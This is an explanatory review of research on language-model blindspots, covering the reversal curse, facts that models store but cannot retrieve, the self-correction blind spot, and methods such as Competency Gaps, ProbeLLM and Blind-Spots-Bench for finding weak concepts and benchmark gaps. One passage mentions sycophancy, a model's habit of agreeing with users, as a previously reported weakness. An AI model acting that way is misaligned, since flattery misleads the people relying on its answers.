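Training on a sentence that names Daphne Barrington before her film lowers the loss by making the film more probable after her name. The loss has no term for the probability of her name given the film, so the update may add the film to the model's representation of her without adding her to its representation of the film. Berglund and colleagues offer this explanation only as a sketch. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports it by comparing Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks. On one reversal test, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%.

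The evidence from real celebrities is weaker. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave Berglund and colleagues 1,573 child-parent pairs. Given the parent's name, it named the celebrity for only 33% of those pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, but Llama-1 models without such training showed the same asymmetry. The researchers suspect that web text seldom puts the parent's name first, but they could not check this without GPT-4's training text.

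### Newer models and remedies

The gap between recalling facts in their original direction and in reverse is smaller in newer models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia. On facts it could reproduce in their original context, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of questions in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Letting it reason before answering cut the gap from 9 percentage points to 2. On multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models.

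Popular facts probably occur in both orders somewhere on the web, which would hide the reversal curse. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that it persists even in models trained on trillions of tokens, because most things are rarely mentioned. They propose training on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words in reverse order but names left intact.

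Another remedy hides words in a sentence and trains the model to restore them. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that this raised accuracy on reversed facts about invented celebrities to 86.4% for BERT and 45.0% for Gemma 3, from almost zero with ordinary next-word training. Accuracy fell to 0% when training never hid the name that the reverse question asks for. In the repaired models, the internal representations of a fact and its reverse remained far apart, and a simple classifier detected no consistent step leading from one to the other. The models seem to have stored the two directions as separate entries rather than as one fact.

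In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", instead of reversed examples, to training data that gave each fact in only one direction. A one-billion-parameter model then answered about 50% of reverse questions correctly, up from nearly zero. This is compatible with Coda-Forno and colleagues' result in one respect, since the added sentences require the model to predict "Alice", though not from her husband's name. The paper also proves that the method works for a one-layer transformer, but the proof assumes that the network already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband".

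### Counting facts or counting sentences

The reversal curse can be seen as a data gap if we count sentences, because no training document contained "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington". But the training data included that fact 30 times in other wordings, so the model has a blindspot if we count facts.

Counting sentences is too strict, because GPT-3 answered 96.7% of questions in unfamiliar wording when the order stayed the same. It is more useful to count each fact together with the direction in which it is stated. Counted this way, the fact about Daphne Barrington's film has 30 examples in one direction and none in the other, which explains why adding reversed text helps. This approach also fits the two separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues found.

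Ma and colleagues' result is harder to explain by missing data alone. Sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" contain no information about whom Alice married, yet adding them let the model answer half of the reverse questions. The forward sentences had therefore supplied enough information to answer those questions, but the model had not learned to use it through ordinary training.

A model that learns "A is B" but does not infer "B is A" has not always made a mistake. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the second statement does not always follow from the first. If the training text says only that Daphne Barrington is a director, there is no reason to expect a model to name her when someone asks for a director. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by using descriptions meant to fit only one person.

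### Facts that a model can recite but not retrieve

Even in the original direction, a model may be unable to answer a question about a sentence it can recite. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) created biographies of 100,000 invented people, giving each a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained small language models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on the other half. The training text included everyone's biography, so the test required no new facts.

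| Biographies in training | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One per person, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One per person, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| Five per person in different wording, fixed order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five per person, wording and order both varied | 96.6% |

Models trained hundreds of times on one biography per person predicted the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy when given the biography from the start. But repetition alone doesn't enable a model to answer questions about a fact.

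To find out where the models stored the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read them from the network's internal numbers at different points in a biography. Right after the person's name, a classifier could hardly predict the employer, and it succeeded only at the word just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned something like "a person born on this date, who studied this subject at this university, works at Meta", and a question that gives only the name supplies none of those cues. When the training biographies varied in wording and order, the name was the only reliable cue, and the classifiers could read all six details right after it.

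A fact that occurs only once in training text has only one wording, which may make it hard to retrieve even if the model memorises it. However, Allen-Zhu and Li found that varying the wording of some people's biographies also raised accuracy for people with one biography each. Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training raised accuracy on the rest to 86.6%, without any rewording. A developer who wants a model to answer questions about a rare document can therefore have another model rewrite it, and can include question-and-answer examples from the start of training.

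Calderon and colleagues looked for the same problem in commercial models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked each question eight times, with $g(q)$ standing for the share of correct answers to question $q$. A model *encodes* a fact $f$ if it can supply the missing detail after reading the text that precedes it on Wikipedia. It *knows* the fact if it can answer questions without that text, in either direction and in two wordings each:

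$$\text{encodes: } \exists\, q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

$E_f$ contains two tasks and $Q_f$ contains four questions. By these definitions, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning first. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most popular pages and 94.5% from the least popular, while its recall of encoded facts fell much more, from 84.6% to 63.3%.

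The definitions produce some of this difference, because a model has to pass only one of two encoding tasks but all four knowledge questions. If it had an independent 80% chance of passing each, it would encode 96% of the facts and know 41%. The effect of reasoning is better evidence that models have trouble retrieving facts. When models built to reason did so before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but did not know, compared with at most 20% of the facts they did not encode. The questions require only one step, so the models had little to work out.

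### Rare tasks in small and large models

Whether a model learns a rare part of its data also depends on the model's size. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) study why larger models learn tasks that smaller ones miss in the same data.

They begin with a simple network that learns several tasks at once and has room for $N$ features. Feature $j$ of task $k$ has the utility

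$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}$$

where $\pi_k$ is how often the task occurs and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is how much the feature contributes to solving it. The best network keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility. Suppose one task makes up 92% of the data and another 8%, and the features of each contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four utilities are 0.92, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.06, and the rare task's first is 0.08. A network with room for three features spends them all on the common task. With room for four, it learns something about the rare one.

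More data in the same proportions would not help the smaller network, because updates from the common task overwrite what it learned from one rare example before it sees the next. A larger network has already learned the common task well, so that task produces only weak updates, and what the network learns from the rare examples can build up.

Huang and colleagues trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with two artificial tasks inserted. One task was to compare arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order. The frequency of the examples ranged from about 1,000 in every batch of training text to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks, and they also solved examples that were not in training. For the same total number of examples, inserting 100 every 100 batches gave worse results than inserting one in every batch.

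No single minimum number of examples can therefore define a data gap for all language models, because a number that is enough for a model with 4 billion parameters may be too few for one with 20 million. Huang and colleagues chose tasks that the smaller models can learn under other conditions, so a lack of capacity alone does not explain the failure. They suggest that adding examples of the rare task may take fewer resources than enlarging the model. However, they did not test models above 4 billion parameters, and learning a rule about arbitrary tokens is quite different from learning a fact such as a person's birthday.

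Larger models can still fail to recall facts they have encoded. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, the share of facts that Gemma 3 failed to encode fell from 85% to 23% as the model grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, but failures to recall encoded facts made up a growing share of its errors.

### The self-correction blind spot

The next failure concerns something the model can do, rather than a fact. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models correct an error in a user's message but not the same error in their own answer. For example, the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's answer, as if the model had written it. The model then continues. Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

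$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's own text})}{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{same error in the user's text})}$$

and sets it to 0 if the model never corrects the user's version. A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in users' text and 20% of those in its own has a blind spot of 0.75. Comparing the two probabilities separates a failure to correct from a lack of knowledge, since a model that corrects the user's sum can evidently do the arithmetic.

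Tsui used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with inserted errors, and 448 harder problems with errors that language models had made. The average blind spot of 14 open models was 64.5%. None were reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). Claude Sonnet 4, tested separately, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word contains no hint about what is wrong, so the models were already able to find the error.

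Tsui attributes the failure to the examples used in fine-tuning, which mostly show polished answers. In five public collections of such examples, the median answer contained no word like "Wait" or "Hmm" that might introduce a correction. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and in two collections of their output, the median answers contained 30 and 170 such words. The 14 models were not necessarily trained on these collections, but an experiment supports the explanation. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. The model improved on mathematical problems even though over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics.

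The training text has enough arithmetic examples, so this blindspot is not a gap in arithmetic data. The text may have too few examples of speakers correcting themselves, though the success of "Wait" suggests that the models had learned about corrections from some of it.

The 64.5% figure is a poor guide to everyday use, because a model would rarely write that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's own. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of these errors. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge, or because they had it but failed to apply it.

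### Searching the training text

A tester can show that a fact was in the training data by inserting it, as Allen-Zhu and Li did, or by searching for it. Scanning trillions of tokens for every question would take too long, so the search tool infini-gram uses a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. The program compares a phrase with the entry in the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats with the other half. This takes about 40 comparisons for a text of 1.3 trillion tokens.

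*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) builds on infini-gram to trace a model's output back to its training text. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the program splits the output into tokens and, from the start of each word, finds the longest stretch that occurs verbatim in the training text. It trims stretches that end in the middle of a word and drops any that lie inside a longer match. In a short biography of Celine Dion, one remaining stretch was "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

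Exact matching has the same weaknesses here as in the counts of missing word sequences. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measures one of them, the failure to recognise reworded text, using code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source first much less often than a competing method, because each new name broke up the match.

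OLMoTrace also starts from the model's output, but someone investigating a failure has to search for the answer the model should have given. If an open model couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, a tester would search its training text for passages that name both mother and son, and note which name comes first. If many passages named the mother first and the model still failed, a lack of text in that order would be a poor explanation. Berglund and colleagues suggest a similar search of the training data for two open models, GPT-J and Bloom. Other researchers have already marked where that data mentions people and places. Allen-Zhu and Li's results give a reason to count the different wordings of a fact as well as its copies.

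Outsiders can't check a model's failures against its training text when the company keeps that text private. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers very probably include it, and then used each model's completions to infer what it had stored. A correct completion of an obscure sentence is fairly good evidence that the model trained on it. A failed completion is ambiguous, because the developers may have filtered out the page, or later updates may have overwritten what the model learned from it. If the page was filtered out, adding it would fill the gap. If the learning was overwritten, the developers might need to repeat the page more often or train a larger model.

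## Finding a language model's weak concepts, and the concepts its tests omit

The tests for the reversal curse and the self-correction blind spot each checked for a failure that somebody already suspected. A developer who has only a language model and its scores on a few benchmarks (sets of test questions with a rule for marking the answers) must first work out where to look for failures. The average score is little help because it can hide large differences between topics. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* cites an analysis of MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, in which the overall score was 54% but scores on different topics ranged from 27% to 74%.

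A topic that the benchmark omits can't lower the score. Such a benchmark gap can hide a blindspot, whatever caused it, and may also help it persist, since developers have little reason to fix a weakness that no benchmark measures.

### Scoring concepts instead of questions

Bohacek and five colleagues at Stanford and Google DeepMind published the paper in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026. Their method, Competency Gaps, is used to look for both concepts a model handles poorly and concepts its benchmarks omit. The model is run on each benchmark question, and a sparse autoencoder attached to one of its layers represents each token's activations as a few concepts. Another language model has given each concept a short label.

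For each question $i$ and concept $c$, the researchers add up the concept's activations over all the tokens and divide by the number of tokens, so that long questions don't count for more. They call the result $s_{c,i}$. The concept's coverage in a benchmark $b$ is its total activation there, divided by the total for an average concept in a dictionary of $K$ concepts:

$$\text{coverage}(b,c) = \frac{\sum_{i \in b} s_{c,i}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c'} \sum_{i \in b} s_{c',i}}$$

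The model's score on the concept is an average of its marks $m_i$, weighted by how active the concept was in each question:

$$\text{score}(b,c) = \frac{\sum_{i \in b} m_i \, s_{c,i}}{\sum_{i \in b} s_{c,i}}$$

Here is an invented benchmark of three questions and the activation of a concept labelled "dates".

| Question | Tokens | Total activation | Activation per token | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
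| How many days lie between two given dates? | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| In which year did a certain treaty take effect? | 20 | 4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Which gas do plants absorb? | 25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The activations per token add up to 0.8. If the average concept has a total of 0.4, the coverage of "dates" is 2, or twice the average. The model's score on "dates" is (0 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.25, although it answered two of the three questions correctly.

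To combine several benchmarks, the researchers average the coverage over all of them, and average the score over those in which the concept is active. They call a concept missing if its average coverage is below $e^{-5}$, about 0.007. The same threshold for the average score defines a model gap, so strictly speaking a model has a gap only if it fails almost every question in which the concept is active.

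### What ten benchmarks left out

The researchers applied the method to five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The ten main benchmarks test factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. The detailed results are for Llama 3.1 8B, whose autoencoder has about 65,000 concepts.

Most concepts had little coverage, while a few had a great deal, including one for English football, "especially about Manchester teams", and one for the start of a new conversation. Nine of the ten benchmarks each missed at least 30% of the concepts in the dictionary. A benchmark doesn't need to cover every concept, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified only 5% of them as relevant to WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, and no more than 35% as relevant to any one benchmark.

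The ten benchmarks together lacked 314 concepts, fewer than 1% of the dictionary. Some concerned law, such as "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements". Many concerned the AI itself, such as an assistant explaining its limitations or why it needs more information. But the method's main version records activations only while the model reads a question, and a concept for something an assistant does might become active only when the model writes its answer. A benchmark could therefore often prompt models to explain their limitations and still appear to lack that concept. The researchers did include the answers when they analysed conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' replies. A concept for rejecting inappropriate requests still had some of the lowest coverage there, so leaving out the answers can't fully explain the gaps.

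The most convincing benchmark gaps are those the researchers checked against the questions. On MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, they looked for pairs of concepts that rarely occurred together, such as "Cuba" with "invasions or military conflict", and "Historical events and organizations" with "Saudi Arabia/Middle East". They then searched the test by keyword and by hand, and found no questions about the Cuban Missile Crisis or the Arab Spring. On SWE-Bench, which asks models to fix faults in real software, compilation and computer security had low coverage, and none of its 12 projects is a compiler or a security tool.

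Coverage measures how a concept compares with the others in the dictionary, not how much testing it needs, which depends on the deployment distribution. A concept with half the average coverage can still appear in hundreds of questions, and another can have twice the average because it activates strongly in a few.

### Weak concepts and their causes

Llama did best on concepts related to programming, data handling and eagerness to help. Its weakest concepts included dates and cooking times, palindromes, the addition sign, and politely rejecting inappropriate requests. The researchers think several of these confirm weaknesses others had already reported, including sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. They believe another weakness, appeals to intuition, had not been reported before.

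The sycophancy result is doubtful. A low score for "politely reject" shows that the model tended to get questions wrong when this concept was active, perhaps because the questions mentioned something offensive. It can't show that the model refuses badly, because most of the benchmarks contain nothing for a model to refuse.

The score is a correlation, and the researchers acknowledge that hard questions can distort it. In the invented example, the model may know the calendar perfectly and have made its mistake in the subtraction. "Subtraction" would then be the real weakness, but "dates" would also get a low score because it was active in the same question. To separate the two, a tester would need some questions with dates but no subtraction, and others with subtraction but no dates.

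Another problem with the strict threshold is that concepts can meet it by luck. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly has a 6.4% chance of getting three given questions all wrong, if the errors are independent. Out of 10,000 concepts that are each active in only three questions, about 640 would therefore score zero by luck. For Llama, the method reports more than 8,000 model gaps. The researchers' lists of weak concepts for Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek include only concepts that were active in at least five benchmarks and 50 questions, which largely removes the effect of luck.

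The researchers tested the method's stability by running it 100 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the questions, and the scores hardly changed. This suggests that the scores don't depend much on which questions were sampled. But the test can't rule out a coincidence, such as dates occurring in hard questions, because most random subsets would share it. Llama's results also looked similar, at the level of broad themes such as time and numbers, when the researchers used an autoencoder made for Gemma.

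In one experiment, the researchers changed the concept directly. "Foreign languages, names" had a low score for Qwen3-4B, so they wrote a logic puzzle about two people. The model solved it in eight of ten runs without names and three of ten with the names Omar and Mahmoud. A difference at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The experiment also had no version with names like John and Peter, so it doesn't separate the effect of foreign names from that of any names at all. Still, this is the right kind of test, and repeating it with a hundred puzzles would take little compute.

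The method doesn't use the training data, so it can't show a developer whether more examples would help. The dates might be scarce in the training text, or plentiful but badly learned. If the training text is public, searching it could help determine which. Concepts missing from the autoencoder's dictionary are a harder problem. A model trained on almost no text about a subject may have no concept for it, and questions about that subject will activate only more general concepts. The method may therefore be least able to identify the weaknesses that the largest data gaps cause.

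### Agreement with other methods

Competency Gaps compares its results with those of two automated testing programs. AutoDetect uses language models to write and mark questions in 116 categories of mathematics, coding and instruction following, and garak tests for security and safety failures. Competency Gaps also found 42 of the 43 weak categories that AutoDetect found in Llama, and all three that garak found.

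Competency Gaps also flagged 73 categories that AutoDetect had not, for a total of 115 out of 116. Picking 115 categories at random would recover, on average, 42.6 of the 43 that AutoDetect flagged. For Gemma, the method flagged every category in AutoDetect and all 11 of the garak categories in the comparison. A category matched several concepts, and it evidently counted as weak even if only some of them were. A false discovery rate like Plumb and colleagues' would show when a method succeeds by flagging nearly everything, but calculating one requires a complete list of Llama's blindspots, which nobody has.

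The paper also compares its method with EvalTree, which Zeng and colleagues proposed in 2025. EvalTree builds a tree of capabilities from a benchmark. A language model describes the skill each question requires, and the program groups similar descriptions into clusters, then clusters those clusters, until a few broad skills branch into many narrow ones. EvalTree then calculates the model's accuracy on each branch with a confidence interval, and flags the branch if even the upper end of the interval is below a chosen threshold. A branch of three failed questions has a wide interval and would usually not be flagged, so luck is less of a problem than for single concepts.

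When Bohacek's team ran EvalTree on MATH, it reported 71 weaknesses for Llama, which solved 42.7% of the problems, but only 4 for Gemma, which solved 5.3%. The number of weaknesses therefore doesn't measure how weak a model is. Gemma probably failed so evenly that a few broad branches covered nearly all of its errors.

The two methods gave developers different weaknesses to work on in the DeepSeek model. EvalTree flagged Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's coefficients to its roots, while Competency Gaps flagged multi-digit numbers. If the model multiplies badly, practice with polynomials won't fix that, though a teacher might find EvalTree's result more useful. Both methods can only sort the questions that a benchmark already has.

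### Searching with new questions

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, cover gaps in benchmarks by having a language model write new questions. Their program, ProbeLLM, starts from an existing benchmark's questions and uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method best known from programs that play board games. Each point in the tree is a question the target model has already answered. The program picks a promising question, writes a new one based on it, and records whether the target model fails.

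ProbeLLM keeps two trees. In one, called Macro, it clusters the questions asked so far, shows a typical question from each cluster to the question-writing model, and requests something on a different topic. In the other, called Micro, it makes small changes to a question, such as replacing a person or a place, to find out whether a failure recurs. To choose which question $v$ to build on among those that branch from $u$, it calculates

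$$\frac{E(v)}{N(v)} + \beta \sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

where $N$ is the number of visits, $E$ is the number of failures they produced, and $\beta$ sets how much the program values the unexplored. Suppose one question has led to 10 new ones and 6 failures, another has led to 2 new ones and 1 failure, and the program has visited their parent 12 times. With $\beta = 0.5$, the values are 0.85 and 1.06, so the program next builds on the second question even though its failure rate is lower. Lakkaraju and colleagues' bandit rule made the same trade.

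The question-writing model writes only questions whose answers it can check by searching the web or running Python. These checks matter because a wrong reference answer would count as a failure of the target model. Huang and colleagues report that human reviewers confirmed the quality of the questions. In the main experiments, GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, marked the answers and described the errors, so the tests could easily miss subjects on which GPT-5.2 is itself unreliable.

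To group the failures, the program embeds each question together with a description of what went wrong. Embedding only the questions would put two chemistry questions in one group even if the model misread one and miscalculated the other. A clustering algorithm then finds the dense groups and sets aside failures that fit none. For each group, a language model sees a few central failures and some from the edge, and writes a description. Each edge failure is paired with the most similar question that the target model got right. These paired successes, which Johnson and colleagues' students did not have, show the language model where the failure stops.

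The researchers ran ProbeLLM on 12 models, starting from each of five benchmarks. The models failed between 31% and 90% of the generated questions. The table compares the number of failure groups from the benchmarks with the number from ProbeLLM.

| Model | Groups from benchmarks | Groups from ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 11 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 18 |
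| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 19 |

ProbeLLM's groups were smaller. For Llama, the groups from each source contained about 240 failures in total, so ProbeLLM's higher group count doesn't come from having more failures to sort. When the researchers clustered equal numbers of failures from both sources together, few groups contained failures from both.

They also fine-tuned two models on the failures they had found. Performance on error-prone questions improved until the training set reached 150–200 examples, then levelled off or fell slightly, while general benchmark scores stayed stable. As with Lippmann and colleagues' repairs, the improvement doesn't show that a shortage of examples caused the errors.

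### 235 questions that people find easy

In October 2025, students in a graduate AI course at the Swiss university EPFL each had to propose five questions that people would find easy and that leading chatbots got wrong. Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) turned about 287 proposals into *Blind-Spots-Bench*, a benchmark of 235 questions, each with a reference solution that lists common mistakes. They removed duplicates, questions that models solved easily, and questions that were too hard for people.

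The questions fall into three categories with 12 subcategories. Object-centred questions involve counting, spatial relations, or matching properties to objects, as in drawing the word "Google" with each letter in a given colour. Abstract reasoning questions include logic, arithmetic, mazes and sudoku. Language and knowledge questions include ones with misleading details and tasks that depend on single characters, such as repeating "12341234" exactly 31 times.

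Santelmo and colleagues tested 38 models, including six that generate images. Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers, and its grades matched human grades on 96.6% of a sample of text answers and 90.9% of a sample of images. The table shows the accuracy of some of the text models, averaged over four attempts.

| Model | Released | Text questions | Questions with a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.0% | 58.7% |
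| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 83.3% | 66.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 73.8% | – |
| Qwen3.5 397B | March 2026 | 71.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 70.6% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 60.4% | 36.0% |

The best image generator, Gemini 3 Pro Image, succeeded on 54.8% of its tasks. No model counted the objects in pictures correctly more than 60% of the time. The top scores in the text column are too close to rank the models, since each figure has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

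GPT-5 was available when the students looked for questions that leading chatbots would get wrong, yet it answered 70.6% of the text questions correctly. Given four attempts at each, it got 82.4% right at least once. The students may have used another chatbot or a setting with less reasoning, but some of the failures they recorded were probably bad luck, and a single wrong answer doesn't establish a blindspot. Santelmo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how well people do, which would be the natural comparison.

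Open models, whose weights are public, tended to score lower on the students' questions than closed models with similar results on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten established tests. Santelmo and colleagues suggest that developers may have tuned the open models to the skills that popular benchmarks emphasise. If so, the established tests have a benchmark gap that makes those models look more capable than they are. But the students wrote their questions to defeat two particular chatbots, and a different pair might have led to a different gap.

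The paper suggests causes for some of the failures but doesn't test them. An image generator may struggle to draw a cat with four eyes because such combinations are very rare in natural data, which would be a data gap. Models that misread a picture may instead be reporting the most common pattern in their training data, in which case the abundance of ordinary examples contributes to the error. Difficulty with single characters may come from the way models split text into tokens. Running Python code should help with that, but while it raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on text questions by 9 percentage points, it lowered GPT-5.4's by 5. Some models wrote correct code but copied the text into it incorrectly.

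### Finding errors and measuring how often they occur

An adaptive search such as ProbeLLM can reach subjects that no benchmark covers, but its error rates don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. With questions based on a set of programming tasks, Llama 3.1 8B failed 46% of AutoDetect's questions and 90% of ProbeLLM's. The model was the same, so the difference comes from the search. A program that searches for failures should find a high error rate. Lakkaraju and colleagues' search drew from each group at random, so its results could support an estimate for that group. But ProbeLLM generates its own questions, and nobody knows how often users would ask similar ones.

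A fixed test gives every model the same questions, so a developer can compare this year's accuracy with last year's. But that accuracy applies only to the kinds of question the test's makers thought to include, in the proportions they happened to choose. Blind-Spots-Bench has 53 questions on spatial reasoning and six on recognising attributes and patterns. These counts reflect what the students tried more than what users need. Drawing the questions at random from real use would correct the proportions but would often miss rare subjects. If one request in 1,000 concerns time zones, a random test of 235 requests has a 79% chance of containing none.

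A developer can use a search to find a suspected weakness and a random sample to measure it. Suppose ProbeLLM finds a group of failures on time zones. The developer randomly selects 200 time-zone requests from usage records, and the model gets 80 of them wrong. Its error rate on the subject is about 40%, which the developer can compare with its error rate on other requests. If time zones make up 0.1% of all requests, these errors affect about 0.04% of the total. The calculation requires usage records, which outside testers seldom have.

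Fixed tests also lose value once they are public. Santelmo and colleagues published their questions with the solutions, and warn that developers could train future models on them. A model might then correctly repeat "12341234" 31 times but fail when asked for 32 repetitions.
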